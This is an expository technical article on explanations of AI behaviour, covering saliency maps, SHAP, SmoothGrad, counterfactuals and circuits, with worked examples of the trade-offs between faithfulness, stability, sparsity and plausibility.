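# Conflicts between stability, faithfulness, sparsity and plausibility in explanations of AI behaviour

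## What explanations of AI behaviour are, and the four properties asked of them

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour describes, in a form that a person can use, why the system produced a particular output or how it produces a certain kind of output. Such explanations are needed because most current systems are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights, often billions of them) are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the network rejected a loan application.

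People who use explanations mostly want four things from them. An explanation should reflect what the system does (faithfulness), stay the same when nothing important changes (stability), be short (sparsity), and make sense to the person reading it (plausibility). It is often hard to get all four at once, and how hard depends a good deal on their definitions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found that researchers often use the same word for different quantities, and that what one author calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity.

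### Saliency maps, chains of thought and circuits

An image classifier computes a score for each class it knows and picks the class with the highest score, say "gazelle". For each pixel, one can calculate how fast the gazelle score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient of the score. If the score were 3a + 2b, with inputs a and b, the gradient would be (3, 2), because a change in a changes the score by three times as much, and a change in b changes it by twice as much. The basic saliency map described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is a picture of the gradient, brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect the class score most.

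*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows such a map for a photograph of a gazelle. The bright pixels match the animal only roughly, and many are in places that no person would pick out. The researchers could not tell in advance whether this scatter was an artefact of using gradients or an accurate picture of how the network classifies. The image illustrates much of the difficulty with the four properties.

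A saliency map is one kind of attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it mattered to an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases another widely used attribution, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features of a case one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in expected output when its value becomes known. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. The scores then add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output.

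The order in which features are revealed can change how much credit each one gets. For example, a lender's model gives 10 points to applicants who have both a job and savings, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a job and half have savings, independently, so the average score is 2.5. For an applicant with both, that leaves 7.5 points to explain. If the job is revealed first, the expected score rises from 2.5 to 5, and revealing the savings then raises it to 10. The job gets a credit of 2.5 and the savings 5. In the other order the credits are swapped, and SHAP averages the two orders to assign 3.75 to each feature. For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and a feature's SHAP score is just its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

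The "expected output when some features are unknown" depends on how the unknown features are filled in. Their values can be drawn from the whole population, or from the values that typically go along with the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model uses income and ignores spending, in a population where high earners spend more. The first choice gives spending a score of zero, while the second gives it some credit because knowing a person's spending helps to predict their income and so the output. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, and that people who report attributions should report the assumptions too.

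A chain of thought is different because the model writes it. Asked "What is 17 times 24?", a language model may first write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that their sum is 408, and then answer 408. This text looks like an explanation, and developers hope to use it to find errors or signs of planned misbehaviour, but it may not describe what produced the answer.

A circuit is an explanation in terms of the network's own parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which makes the wiring easier to trace. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 edges (non-zero weights between nodes). It works in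 two steps:

1. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active on a quotation mark of either type. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. Later, an attention head, a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

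To check that these 12 nodes perform the task, Gao and colleagues used ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with a neutral value, in this case its average over the training text, and seeing what changes. They ablated everything outside the circuits for their tasks, and the models still performed the tasks. Performance fell severely when they ablated only the circuits. Researchers can also ablate parts of an input, by deleting a word or greying out a patch of an image.

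### How researchers measure the four properties

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed or how it would behave. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate why people want faithfulness using the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's real reasons. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves information out, so it will be wrong on some inputs.

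Two measures of that degree are common. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared distance to the gradient, which is the sum of the squared differences between each entry of the attribution and the matching entry of the gradient, over all the inputs of interest. A perfect attribution has an error of 0. For the toy score 3a + 2b, the attribution (3, 2) has an error of 0, and the attribution (3, 0), which leaves out b, has an error of 4.

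The other measure removes the features that the explanation names and records how much the output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a set of benchmarks for models that classify text, applies this measure to the words a model marks as its reasons and calls it comprehensiveness. If a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and 0.40 once the marked words are removed, the explanation scores 0.55. *ERASER* also tests sufficiency by keeping only the marked words and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

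These two measures can contradict each other. Consider a score that rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the feature is at 3, the gradient is zero, so an attribution of zero is perfectly faithful by the first measure. But setting the feature to 0 reduces the score to zero, so by the second measure an explanation that leaves the feature out has missed the only thing that mattered. Neither measure is wrong, but they disagree because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and removing the feature is a large change.

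*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) makes this dependence explicit. Its infidelity measure uses the attribution to predict how the output will respond to each of a range of changes to the input, then averages the squared errors of the predictions. The best possible attribution depends on which changes are used, so "the most faithful attribution" has no meaning until someone specifies the changes they care about. For tiny changes to single features, the best attribution is the gradient. When single features are set to zero, the best attribution multiplied by the input gives the effect of deleting each feature on its own. With a certain weighting over groups of features, the same product gives the Shapley value.

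**Stability** is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. Subhash and colleagues observe that users tend to assume an explanation of one case applies to similar cases, and may act wrongly if it doesn't. An unstable method can also be abused. For example, someone could alter a medical scan invisibly so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves away from the tumour. Yeh and colleagues measure stability by the maximum of ‖E(y) − E(x)‖ over all inputs y within a small distance r of the input x, where E(x) is the explanation for x. A lower value means a more stable explanation. Because a single point can determine the maximum, some researchers prefer the average change, but the average can be low even when there is a point an adversary could exploit.

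**Sparsity** means that an explanation names few elements. The simplest measure is the number of non-zero entries or, for a circuit, the number of edges, which Gao and colleagues use as their main measure of interpretability. People want sparse explanations because they take less effort to read. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant, who needs a short list of things to change, with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who will accept a long list if it leaves nothing out. Counting non-zero entries is less practical for raw saliency maps, whose entries may be small but are rarely exactly zero. Tadesse and colleagues instead add up the absolute values of the entries, which is much easier to optimise. However, that sum also falls when every score shrinks in proportion and no feature drops out, so it is only a proxy for sparsity.

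**Plausibility** is how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to a human. Researchers either ask people to rate explanations or, like DeYoung and colleagues, compare them with what people marked independently. Suppose an annotator and the model each mark four consecutive words of a review as the evidence, and three of those words are the same. The overlap is three of the five words that either one marked, or 0.6, and the benchmark counts anything above 0.5 as a match. The human standard also varies somewhat. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotators agreed with one another at 0.85 on a fact-checking dataset and at 0.62 on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

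The argument for plausibility is that people can hardly check or act on an explanation they cannot connect to anything they know. Not everyone accepts it as a property explanations should have. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists only sparsity, stability and faithfulness as requirements. Subhash and colleagues reject plausibility. They argue that an implausible explanation points either to a faulty method, which is a failure of faithfulness, or to a faulty model, in which case the explanation has correctly exposed the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg keep plausibility as a separate criterion but insist that human judgement of an explanation is not evidence of its faithfulness.

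Legibility is how easily a person can read and follow a text or diagram. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, but it is a weaker notion. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score the legibility of chains of thought from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. They state that a chain of thought can be legible even if its reasoning is confused or has nothing to do with the final answer. For example, if a model writes in clear English that 17 times 24 must be 400 because 400 is a round number, its explanation is legible, but few readers would find it plausible.

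### Three kinds of stability

"Something that should not matter" covers several different things, and a method can be stable against one of them and not another.

Input stability means that similar inputs to one fixed model get similar explanations. Smilkov and colleagues tested the gradient of an image classifier by moving in small steps between two images that people cannot tell apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply, by amounts that were large even compared with the gradient's largest entry.

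Retraining stability requires that models trained in the same way, but with a different random seed or sample of data, get similar explanations. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning 200 copies of a language model with identical settings apart from the seed, which determines the order of the training examples, the neurons that training switches off at random, and the starting values of the final layer. The researchers kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only texts that all of those models labelled alike. Their explanation method involves no randomness, so any difference between two models' explanations of the same text must come from training. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) varies the data instead, comparing saliency maps from two image classifiers trained on non-overlapping sets of 500,000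 images each.

An explanation method has sampling stability when rerunning it, or drawing another sample of prompts or outputs, gives a similar explanation. SHAP can lack this stability because exact SHAP scores require the model's expected output for every subset of features, over a million subsets for 20 features, so most software works from a random sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a model that confidently rejected a credit applicant. Rerunning the same SHAP procedure on the same model and applicant produced a different set of top-ranked features: savings, checking account status and credit history.

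How much each source of randomness contributes depends on the method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five networks per university course with different seeds, then ran the explanation method five times with different seeds on one network. The importance scores changed a lot with the network's seed but much less with the explanation method's seed, and for two courses the latter hardly changed them at all. The method searches for small changes to a student's data that would alter the prediction, so the result does not carry over to SHAP. It does show that a method can give nearly the same answer on every run and still give a different one after the network is retrained.

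Some changes in an explanation are desirable. Subhash and colleagues note that replacing all of a trained network's weights with random numbers should change its explanations a great deal, because they now explain a different model.

### Perfect scores from useless explanations

Each property is trivial to satisfy if one gives up the others. Yeh and colleagues show that a constant explanation, which gives every input the same attribution whatever the model does, has the best possible stability, because its largest change over any neighbourhood is zero. It also stays the same under retraining and resampling. An explanation that names no features is perfectly sparse and, because it is constant, perfectly stable as well.

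A copy of the model is a trivially faithful explanation because it reproduces every output on every input, but it does not help anyone who could not read the original. Lundberg and Lee similarly argue that only a simple model can be its own best explanation, because people cannot understand a complex one. The gradient is also a trivial answer under the squared-distance measure, where it scores perfectly by definition, however noisy it looks. Copying the annotator's marks is enough for a perfect plausibility score, and it does not require running the model.

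A high score on one property is weak evidence that an explanation is good, and the interesting cases are those where an explanation has to do well on several at once. This is easiest for linear models. The gradient of 3a + 2b is (3, 2) at every input, so the attribution (3, 2) is exactly faithful and never changes between inputs. Tadesse and colleagues, who list faithfulness, stability, sparsity and smoothness (similar scores for similar features), state that no explanation can be best on all four unless the model's gradient is constant. A constant gradient is necessary but not sufficient, because a linear model with a thousand non-zero weights has a perfectly faithful and input-stable attribution that is not sparse, with a thousand entries.

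## Why an explanation cannot be both faithful and stable when the model is unstable

A nonlinear model behaves differently at different inputs, so an explanation that follows its behaviour has to differ too, by an amount that depends on the model. Suppose two loan applications are almost identical, but the model scores one far above the other. An explanation that accounts for both scores must change sharply between them, and applicants who compare their explanations will find them inconsistent. Stability here means stability across similar inputs, not across retraining or random sampling.

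### SHAP scores change at least as much as the output

For SHAP the argument takes one line of algebra, which Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) set out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. Recall how the SHAP scores φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x) of an input x with d features relate to the output:

f(x) = φ₁(x) + … + φ_d(x) + average output

Suppose that, within some region around x, each score φ_i moves by at most e_i. SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average output, and the average is the same for every input, so the output can move by at most e₁ + … + e_d. A large change in the output therefore requires a large change in at least one score. If a lender's model with five features gives one applicant 8 points and a near-identical applicant 3, the five SHAP scores must fall by 5 in total, so at least one must fall by 1 or more. A better algorithm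 for computing SHAP cannot prevent this, because SHAP scores have this sum by definition.

Günther and colleagues studied a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted age's SHAP score for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Some scores were positive and others negative, even among patients of nearly the same age. A doctor who saw only one patient's score could not know that the scores varied this way.

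So an unstable model makes SHAP unstable. A stable model also makes SHAP stable, at least roughly. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. They prove that the SHAP scores then satisfy

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y. With four features and L = 2, the scores can move at most 8 times as far as the input. This holds when SHAP fills in unknown features with fixed values or with values drawn from the whole population. If it uses values that typically go along with the known ones, the bound gets an extra term, which is large when those typical values shift quickly as the known features change. In that case SHAP can be unstable because of the data, even if the model is very stable.

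Someone who wants stable SHAP scores can therefore train a more stable model. Lin and colleagues did this with weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Smaller weights in each layer limit how much a network can amplify a change in its input, so L tends to be smaller. On a wine-quality dataset and on images of handwritten digits, networks trained with more weight decay had more stable Shapley attributions. The bound is of limited use for a particular network, because it relies on the steepest slope anywhere in the model and is often far too pessimistic.

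Stable scores can still be misleading. For another heart patient, Günther and colleagues found that the SHAP score for age rose steadily with age among similar patients, which suggests that the model predicts higher risk for older patients. But when they varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. This can happen whenever features interact. Suppose the output is a × b, where a and b are independent and b averages 3 over the population. The SHAP score for a is then ½ × (a − average of a) × (b + 3). For an input with b = −1, this score rises by 1 when a rises by 1, while the output falls by 1. The scores still add up to the correct total because the score for b falls by 2. Additive models, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, avoid this problem because each SHAP score depends only on its own feature.

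### A wavy function and its average slope

The gradient can be much less stable than SHAP on the same model. Consider the function

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

which climbs steadily overall, with small, fast waves on top. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which runs from −4 to 6 and back every 0.126 units of x. With only one feature, the SHAP score is just f(x) minus a constant, so it never changes by more than 6 times the change in x. The gradient can change by up to 250 times the change in x. A model can therefore have a fairly stable output and a wildly unstable gradient, and for gradient explanations it is the stability of the gradient that matters.

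One remedy is to average the slope over nearby inputs. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x and averaging the slope over the noise cancels the waves and gives 1 everywhere, to four decimal places. This explanation is almost perfectly stable, but it is wrong about what the function does nearby. Between x = 0.031 (the top of a wave) and x = 0.094 (the bottom of the same wave), a slope of 1 implies a rise of 0.063, but f falls by 0.137, so someone who made this change to raise the output would lower it instead.

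The averaged slope is the right answer if the question is about the long-run trend. From x = 0 to x = 10, f rises by 9.95. The averaged slope predicts a rise of 10, while the exact slope at x = 0, which is 6, predicts 60. However far x moves, the waves never put the averaged slope's prediction off by more than 0.2.

In this example, averaging reduces faithfulness for small steps and improves it for large ones. Sarpong and Commey cite a result of Yeh and colleagues that smoothing an attribution makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity. SmoothGrad applies this averaging to saliency maps, and researchers have measured its drawbacks there.

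### A theorem about models that jump

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn the inheritance argument into a general theorem. They call an explanation E locally faithful at x if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every input y close to x,

distance between E(x) and E(y) ≥ c × |f(x) − f(y)|

In words, the explanation must change by at least a fixed multiple, c, of the change in the output. The theorem is that no locally faithful explanation can be stable at a point x where the model is discontinuous, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to x can change the output by at least some fixed amount h. When the output changes by at least h, the explanation must change by at least c × h, however small the change to x. Stability would require the change in the explanation to shrink to zero as the change to x does.

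The result follows mostly from its condition, which requires an explanation to change whenever the output does. An explanation that meets this condition can be expected to jump when the output jumps. Sengupta and colleagues introduced the condition to exclude constant explanations and describe it as mild, but it excludes much more. For example, the gradient of a linear model fails the condition because it stays the same while the output changes from input to input, even though it is exactly faithful by the squared-distance measure. The same paper uses this gradient as its example of perfect stability.

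SHAP does meet the condition, with c = 1, if the distance between two explanations is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores. The theorem therefore gives a substantive result for SHAP, although the algebra above had already shown it.

A lender's rule might give a score of 1 to anyone earning at least 30,000 and 0 to everyone else. The SHAP value for income then jumps by 1 between an applicant earning 29,999 and one earning 30,001. The gradient is zero for both applicants, so it is stable, but it does not show that income determines the score.

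Decision trees and random forests jump like this. Most neural networks are continuous, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the inequality still limits how stable an explanation can be where the output changes steeply. If the output rises by 0.9 over a very short distance, a locally faithful explanation has to change by at least 0.9c over the same distance. Sengupta and colleagues suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability only away from the jumps.

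### Advice that has to change direction

A conflict can remain however smooth the model is, as Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They study recourse, meaning changes that a person can make to get a better decision, such as paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan.

In their setting, a user can move an input x by at most a distance δ, possibly with further restrictions, such as being able to change only a few features. The user is satisfied if the move brings a benefit of at least τ, such as a credit score that is τ points higher. An attribution is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever some satisfactory input is within reach, the attribution points straight towards one. This requirement is lenient, because any such direction will do, the length of the attribution does not matter, and the attribution can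 be anything when no satisfactory input is within reach. It is also a form of faithfulness, because the direction of an attribution implies something about how the model would behave if the input moved that way.

Their stability requirement is also lenient. The attribution only has to be continuous, so it can change arbitrarily fast as long as it never jumps.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A constant attribution is continuous, and a counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest input that would get the decision the user wants, always provides recourse if any is available. The theorem is that for every δ > 0 and every τ there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements. It assumes that the benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move, that some change of output would satisfy a user who is not already satisfied, and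 that users can move along a long enough straight line of inputs.

The proof uses such a model with a single real input, x. With δ = 8, the output is 0 when x is between −6 and 6, rises linearly to 1 at x = −7 and x = 7, and stays at 1 beyond those points. Users want an output of 1.

1. A user at x = −2 who moves right can get no further than 6, where the output is still 0. Moving left by 5 reaches −7 and succeeds. The attribution at −2 must therefore be negative, and by symmetry the attribution at 2 must be positive.
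2. A continuous quantity that is negative at −2 and positive at 2 must be zero somewhere in between.
3. Every user in between can succeed, because anyone at 1 or below can reach −7 and anyone at −1 or above can reach 7. An attribution of zero points nowhere, so at that point it fails to provide recourse.

If the model has more features but its output depends on only one of them, the same reasoning applies to that feature's entry in the attribution.

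Even for a well-behaved model such as f(x) = x², the gradient can fail to show users how to raise the output. Suppose users can move x by up to 2 and want to raise the output by at least 1. Between −0.75 and 0.75 they can succeed by moving in either direction, and further out they can succeed only by moving away from zero. The gradient, 2x, is continuous and correctly describes the effect of tiny changes everywhere. But at x = 0 it is zero, although a user there could raise the output by as much as 4 by moving either way. SmoothGrad also gives 2x, so it fails at the same point.

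The conflict here is different from the one in the wavy function. Both x² and its gradient change gently, but the direction a person should move changes abruptly. It has to change somewhere, because people on the left need to go left and people on the right need to go right.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with an automatic check of profile pictures. The check subtracts the average brightness of the background from that of the person, squares the difference, and accepts the picture if the result is above a threshold. The researchers made 53 greyscale pictures from a simple icon of a person and chose a threshold that corresponds to a brightness difference of about 77.

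If the person is slightly lighter than the background, the gradient points toward lightening the person and darkening the background. If the person is slightly darker, it points the opposite way. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero at every pixel, so the saliency map is blank even though either change would have worked.

The researchers tried other methods on such a picture. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, also gave a blank map. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an image, gave either zero everywhere or the same large positive score everywhere, depending on how it divided the picture into regions. None of these maps helped, because brightening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged.

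How much this matters in practice is debatable. The gradient of x² fails only at x = 0, and few real photographs have exactly zero contrast. But continuity is a weak guarantee for the user. At x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 the gradients are −0.002 and 0.002, which are very close in value but amount to opposite advice. Someone who acts only on the direction would still call this explanation unstable.

Counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem. They always provide recourse, but they can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) considers a model that rejects every input inside a circle and accepts those outside. If the circle has radius 1, two inputs on opposite sides of the centre, each 0.01 from it, are only 0.02 apart. Their nearest counterfactuals are just outside opposite sides of the circle,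 about 2 apart.

The centre is the only point with no unique nearest exit, and such points take up no volume for any classifier where users can move without restrictions. Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing them for that reason. Each such point is surrounded by users whose near neighbours get very different explanations, and in extreme cases every user could be close to one. If one of the two properties must be given up, they would keep recourse, because the explanation is meant to provide it.

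### Ways around the conflict

Some models avoid this problem. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the accepted inputs form a convex region (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points), the counterfactual explanation provides recourse and is continuous. Every rejected input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which moves smoothly as the rejected input moves. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but the picture check does not, because it accepts light people on dark backgrounds and dark people on light ones but rejects the pictures halfway between. Few models in practical use are likely to meet the condition, since adding a single squared feature to a linear model can break it.

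The conflict also depends on what users are able to do. For users who can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues work out exactly when a continuous attribution with recourse exists. When there is only one feature to change and nobody is already satisfied, the condition is that the users who can be helped can be divided into a group told to go left and a group told to go right, with neither group touching the other. In the example on the line, suppose that users can move by only 5 instead of 8. Those between −2 and 2 can no longer reach an output of 1, so the attribution can pass through zero there, and the conflict disappears even though the model has not changed. This result is slightly uncomfortable, because the explanation becomes stable only when some users cannot be helped.

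Another option is to explain the decision using different features. Advice to increase the contrast is correct for every rejected picture, including one with no contrast, and it never changes direction. But when a picture has no contrast, this explanation leaves the user to choose whether to lighten or darken the background.

The most general solution is to give several explanations at once. At the centre of the circle, a list of exits in all directions need not change abruptly when the input moves a little. Leofante and Potyka return every counterfactual that is at most ε further away than the nearest one. They prove that if two inputs get the same decision and are less than ε/2 apart, each input's list contains the other's nearest counterfactual. Let the inputs x and y be a distance s apart, and let c be the nearest counterfactual of x. The distance from y to c is at most s more than the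 distance from x to c, which is at most s more than the distance from y to its own nearest counterfactual. So c is at most 2s further from y than y's nearest counterfactual is, and 2s is less than ε.

This guarantee covers the nearest counterfactuals but not the whole list, since those at the edge of the tolerance can drop off after an arbitrarily small step. The larger drawback is that the list may not be sparse. It can be infinite when features are continuous and can grow exponentially with the number of features when they are discrete.

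Leofante and Potyka therefore also built a short version. It starts from training examples that got the other decision, keeps nearby ones that lie in clearly different directions, and moves each towards the user's input until it is just across the decision boundary. In their tests it returned at most five counterfactuals. To compare its stability with that of DiCE, a standard method for producing varied counterfactuals, they added a little random noise to an input and measured how far the list moved. The average distance between the old and new lists was 0.21 against 0.33 for DiCE on a diabetes dataset, and 0.88 against 1.73 on a dataset of online news articles. The short lists are more stable than DiCE's, but they no longer have the guarantee.

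A provider can also leave the explanation as it is and state where it holds. Günther and colleagues propose doing this with explanation cards, which add such information to an ordinary explanation. In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on German credit data turned down an applicant who had no savings. According to the counterfactual explanation, the applicant would have been approved with savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and the same holds for similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings. For a SHAP explanation of a prediction about a patient, the card shows the scores of similar patients and how far the prediction actually moves when one feature changes. The jumps remain, but users can tell whether they are near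 one.

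## Smoothing saliency maps: stability gained and faithfulness lost

Averaging the slope of a wavy function over nearby inputs gave a stable explanation that was wrong about small steps and right about large ones. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the maps less faithful, mostly because they compare the maps with different things.

### How SmoothGrad works

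The method of Smilkov and colleagues has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the image x and add random Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score f for each noisy copy.
3. Average the n gradients, pixel by pixel.

As a formula,

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + z₁) + … + ∇f(x + zₙ)]

where ∇f is the gradient and each z is a fresh draw of noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when σ was 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map of a photograph looks like.

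Because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score, a SmoothGrad map made from enough noisy copies of x is the exact gradient of the network's average score over noisy versions of x, which is a different function from f. The map would be perfectly faithful to a deployed network that computed this average, but when f itself is deployed, the map describes a smoothed version of it.

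Some of the noisy copies have pixel values that no real image can have. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.15, a pixel at 0.95 exceeds 1 in 37% of the copies, and SmoothGrad includes the network's behaviour on these invalid images in its average. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats this as a second source of noise, which SmoothGrad adds while removing the first, and puts its share as high as 12.62%.

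### Maps from retrained networks

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia ask what smoothing does for retraining stability. Suppose that two trained networks give scores that never differ by more than ε. Their gradients can still be very different, like those of the wavy function and a straight line. Their smoothed gradients cannot, thanks to an identity that holds for Gaussian noise:

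average of ∇f(x + z) = average of f(x + z) × z / σ²

The right-hand side contains the network's scores but not its slopes, so if the scores differ by at most ε, the two smoothed gradients are at most about 0.8 × ε/σ apart. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.16, however many pixels the image has.

Ye and Farnia prove a bound of this kind for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. Their stability error measures how much replacing one training example can affect a map's distance from the average map over all possible training sets. For the raw gradient, the bound on this error falls as the training set grows and rises with the number of training steps. Smoothing multiplies the bound by a constant times (1/σ)^p, where p = 1/(βc + 1). Here β describes how quickly the slope of the training loss changes as the weights change, and c sets the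 size of the steps. If βc = 1, quadrupling σ halves the bound.

They also show that the expected distance between the smoothed map and the raw gradient is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of inputs and Λ depends on the network's weights, so doubling σ doubles the bound.

Both results are upper limits, so the second one allows a smoothed map to move away from the raw gradient but doesn't show that it must. For a linear model, for example, SmoothGrad returns the raw gradient whatever σ is. The evidence for a trade-off in image classifiers comes from the experiments on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). As σ grew, the maps of two networks trained on separate data moved steadily closer together and further from their own raw gradients.

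Part of the gain in stability may be trivial. The identity above implies that the smoothed gradient of a network with bounded scores shrinks towards zero as σ grows, and two maps that are almost zero are close together whatever their patterns. Checking whether the two networks' maps highlight the same pixels is a better test. With σ at 15% of the pixel range, the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of the two maps rose from 0.061 to 0.122 for the ImageNet networks. The maps shared roughly 109 of their top 500 pixels after smoothing, compared with 57 before, so they still disagreed about most of them. Structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical pictures, rose from 0.163 to 0.227.

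Smoothing also doesn't help every method. Grad-CAM draws a coarse heat map from one of the network's late layers, and its maps were already very similar across the two networks, at 0.872. Smoothing lowered this to 0.846, although the overlap of the top pixels rose. Smoothing also lowered the similarity of Integrated Gradients maps from 0.268 to 0.242 across two networks of different designs, a Swin Transformer and a ConvNeXt.

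More agreement between maps may not always be better, either. If two networks have learned different things, their maps should differ. *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (Bansal, 2020) compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to ignore adversarial noise in the pixels. Their gradient maps differ, but several methods for removing noise made the two classifiers' maps look about 1.5 times more similar. Someone who saw only the cleaned maps could conclude that the classifiers work similarly.

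### Why researchers disagree about the cost

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, were the first to state the trade-off. They studied input stability, especially against small malicious changes to an image that alter its explanation. They prove that a stable model automatically has stable explanations. For an unstable model, averaging over nearby inputs gives strictly more stable explanations, but these may be less faithful. They prove that SmoothGrad has this trade-off and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network.

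Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved that a sparsified version of SmoothGrad is certifiably robust, which means one can calculate a limit on how much any small change to the image, even a malicious one, can alter the map.

However, four years before Tan and Tian, Yeh and colleagues reported that smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the maximum change in the map under small changes to the image, from 0.86 to 0.23. It also reduced infidelity, the error in predicting changes to the output, from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were less consistent on photographs. On CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, but the map was no more stable. On ImageNet, the maximum change halved, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

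These results are compatible because the researchers tested how well the maps predict the effects of changes of different sizes. Yeh and colleagues used large changes, such as replacing a digit with an almost black image or removing square patches from a photograph. Ye and Farnia measured the distance to the raw gradient, which is the best possible predictor of the effects of vanishingly small changes, so no smoothed map can beat the raw one on their measure.

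Yeh and colleagues give an example in their appendix of how the raw gradient can miss a feature that matters for large changes. The function has two inputs, a and b. When a is larger than b, the gradient is (1, 0) if the gap between them, rounded down to a whole number, is even, and (0, 1) if it is odd. The output therefore rises with a alone, then with b alone, in alternating strips one unit wide.

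At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the gap is 8.1, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). Raising b by 4 takes the output to 18, although the gradient suggests that b is irrelevant. Averaging the gradient over a very wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2. The averaged gradient is also the same nearly everywhere, whereas the raw gradient flips to (0, 1) when b reaches 12.1.

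Yeh and colleagues also prove a general condition under which smoothing helps:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the raw maps nearby

C₂ is small when the raw maps at nearby inputs have errors in opposite directions, which averaging cancels. C₁ compares how much the network's response to the change varies between nearby inputs with how large the raw maps' errors are. If the changes are large and the gradient fluctuates a lot, C₁ can be small, and the factor in front can be below 1. If the changes are vanishingly small, as in the case Ye and Farnia measured, C₁ is 1 for gradient maps and the guarantee no longer applies.

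Even for large changes, increasing the smoothing eventually makes explanations less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues increased the noise on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0, stability kept improving, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The two camps agree that heavy smoothing has this effect.

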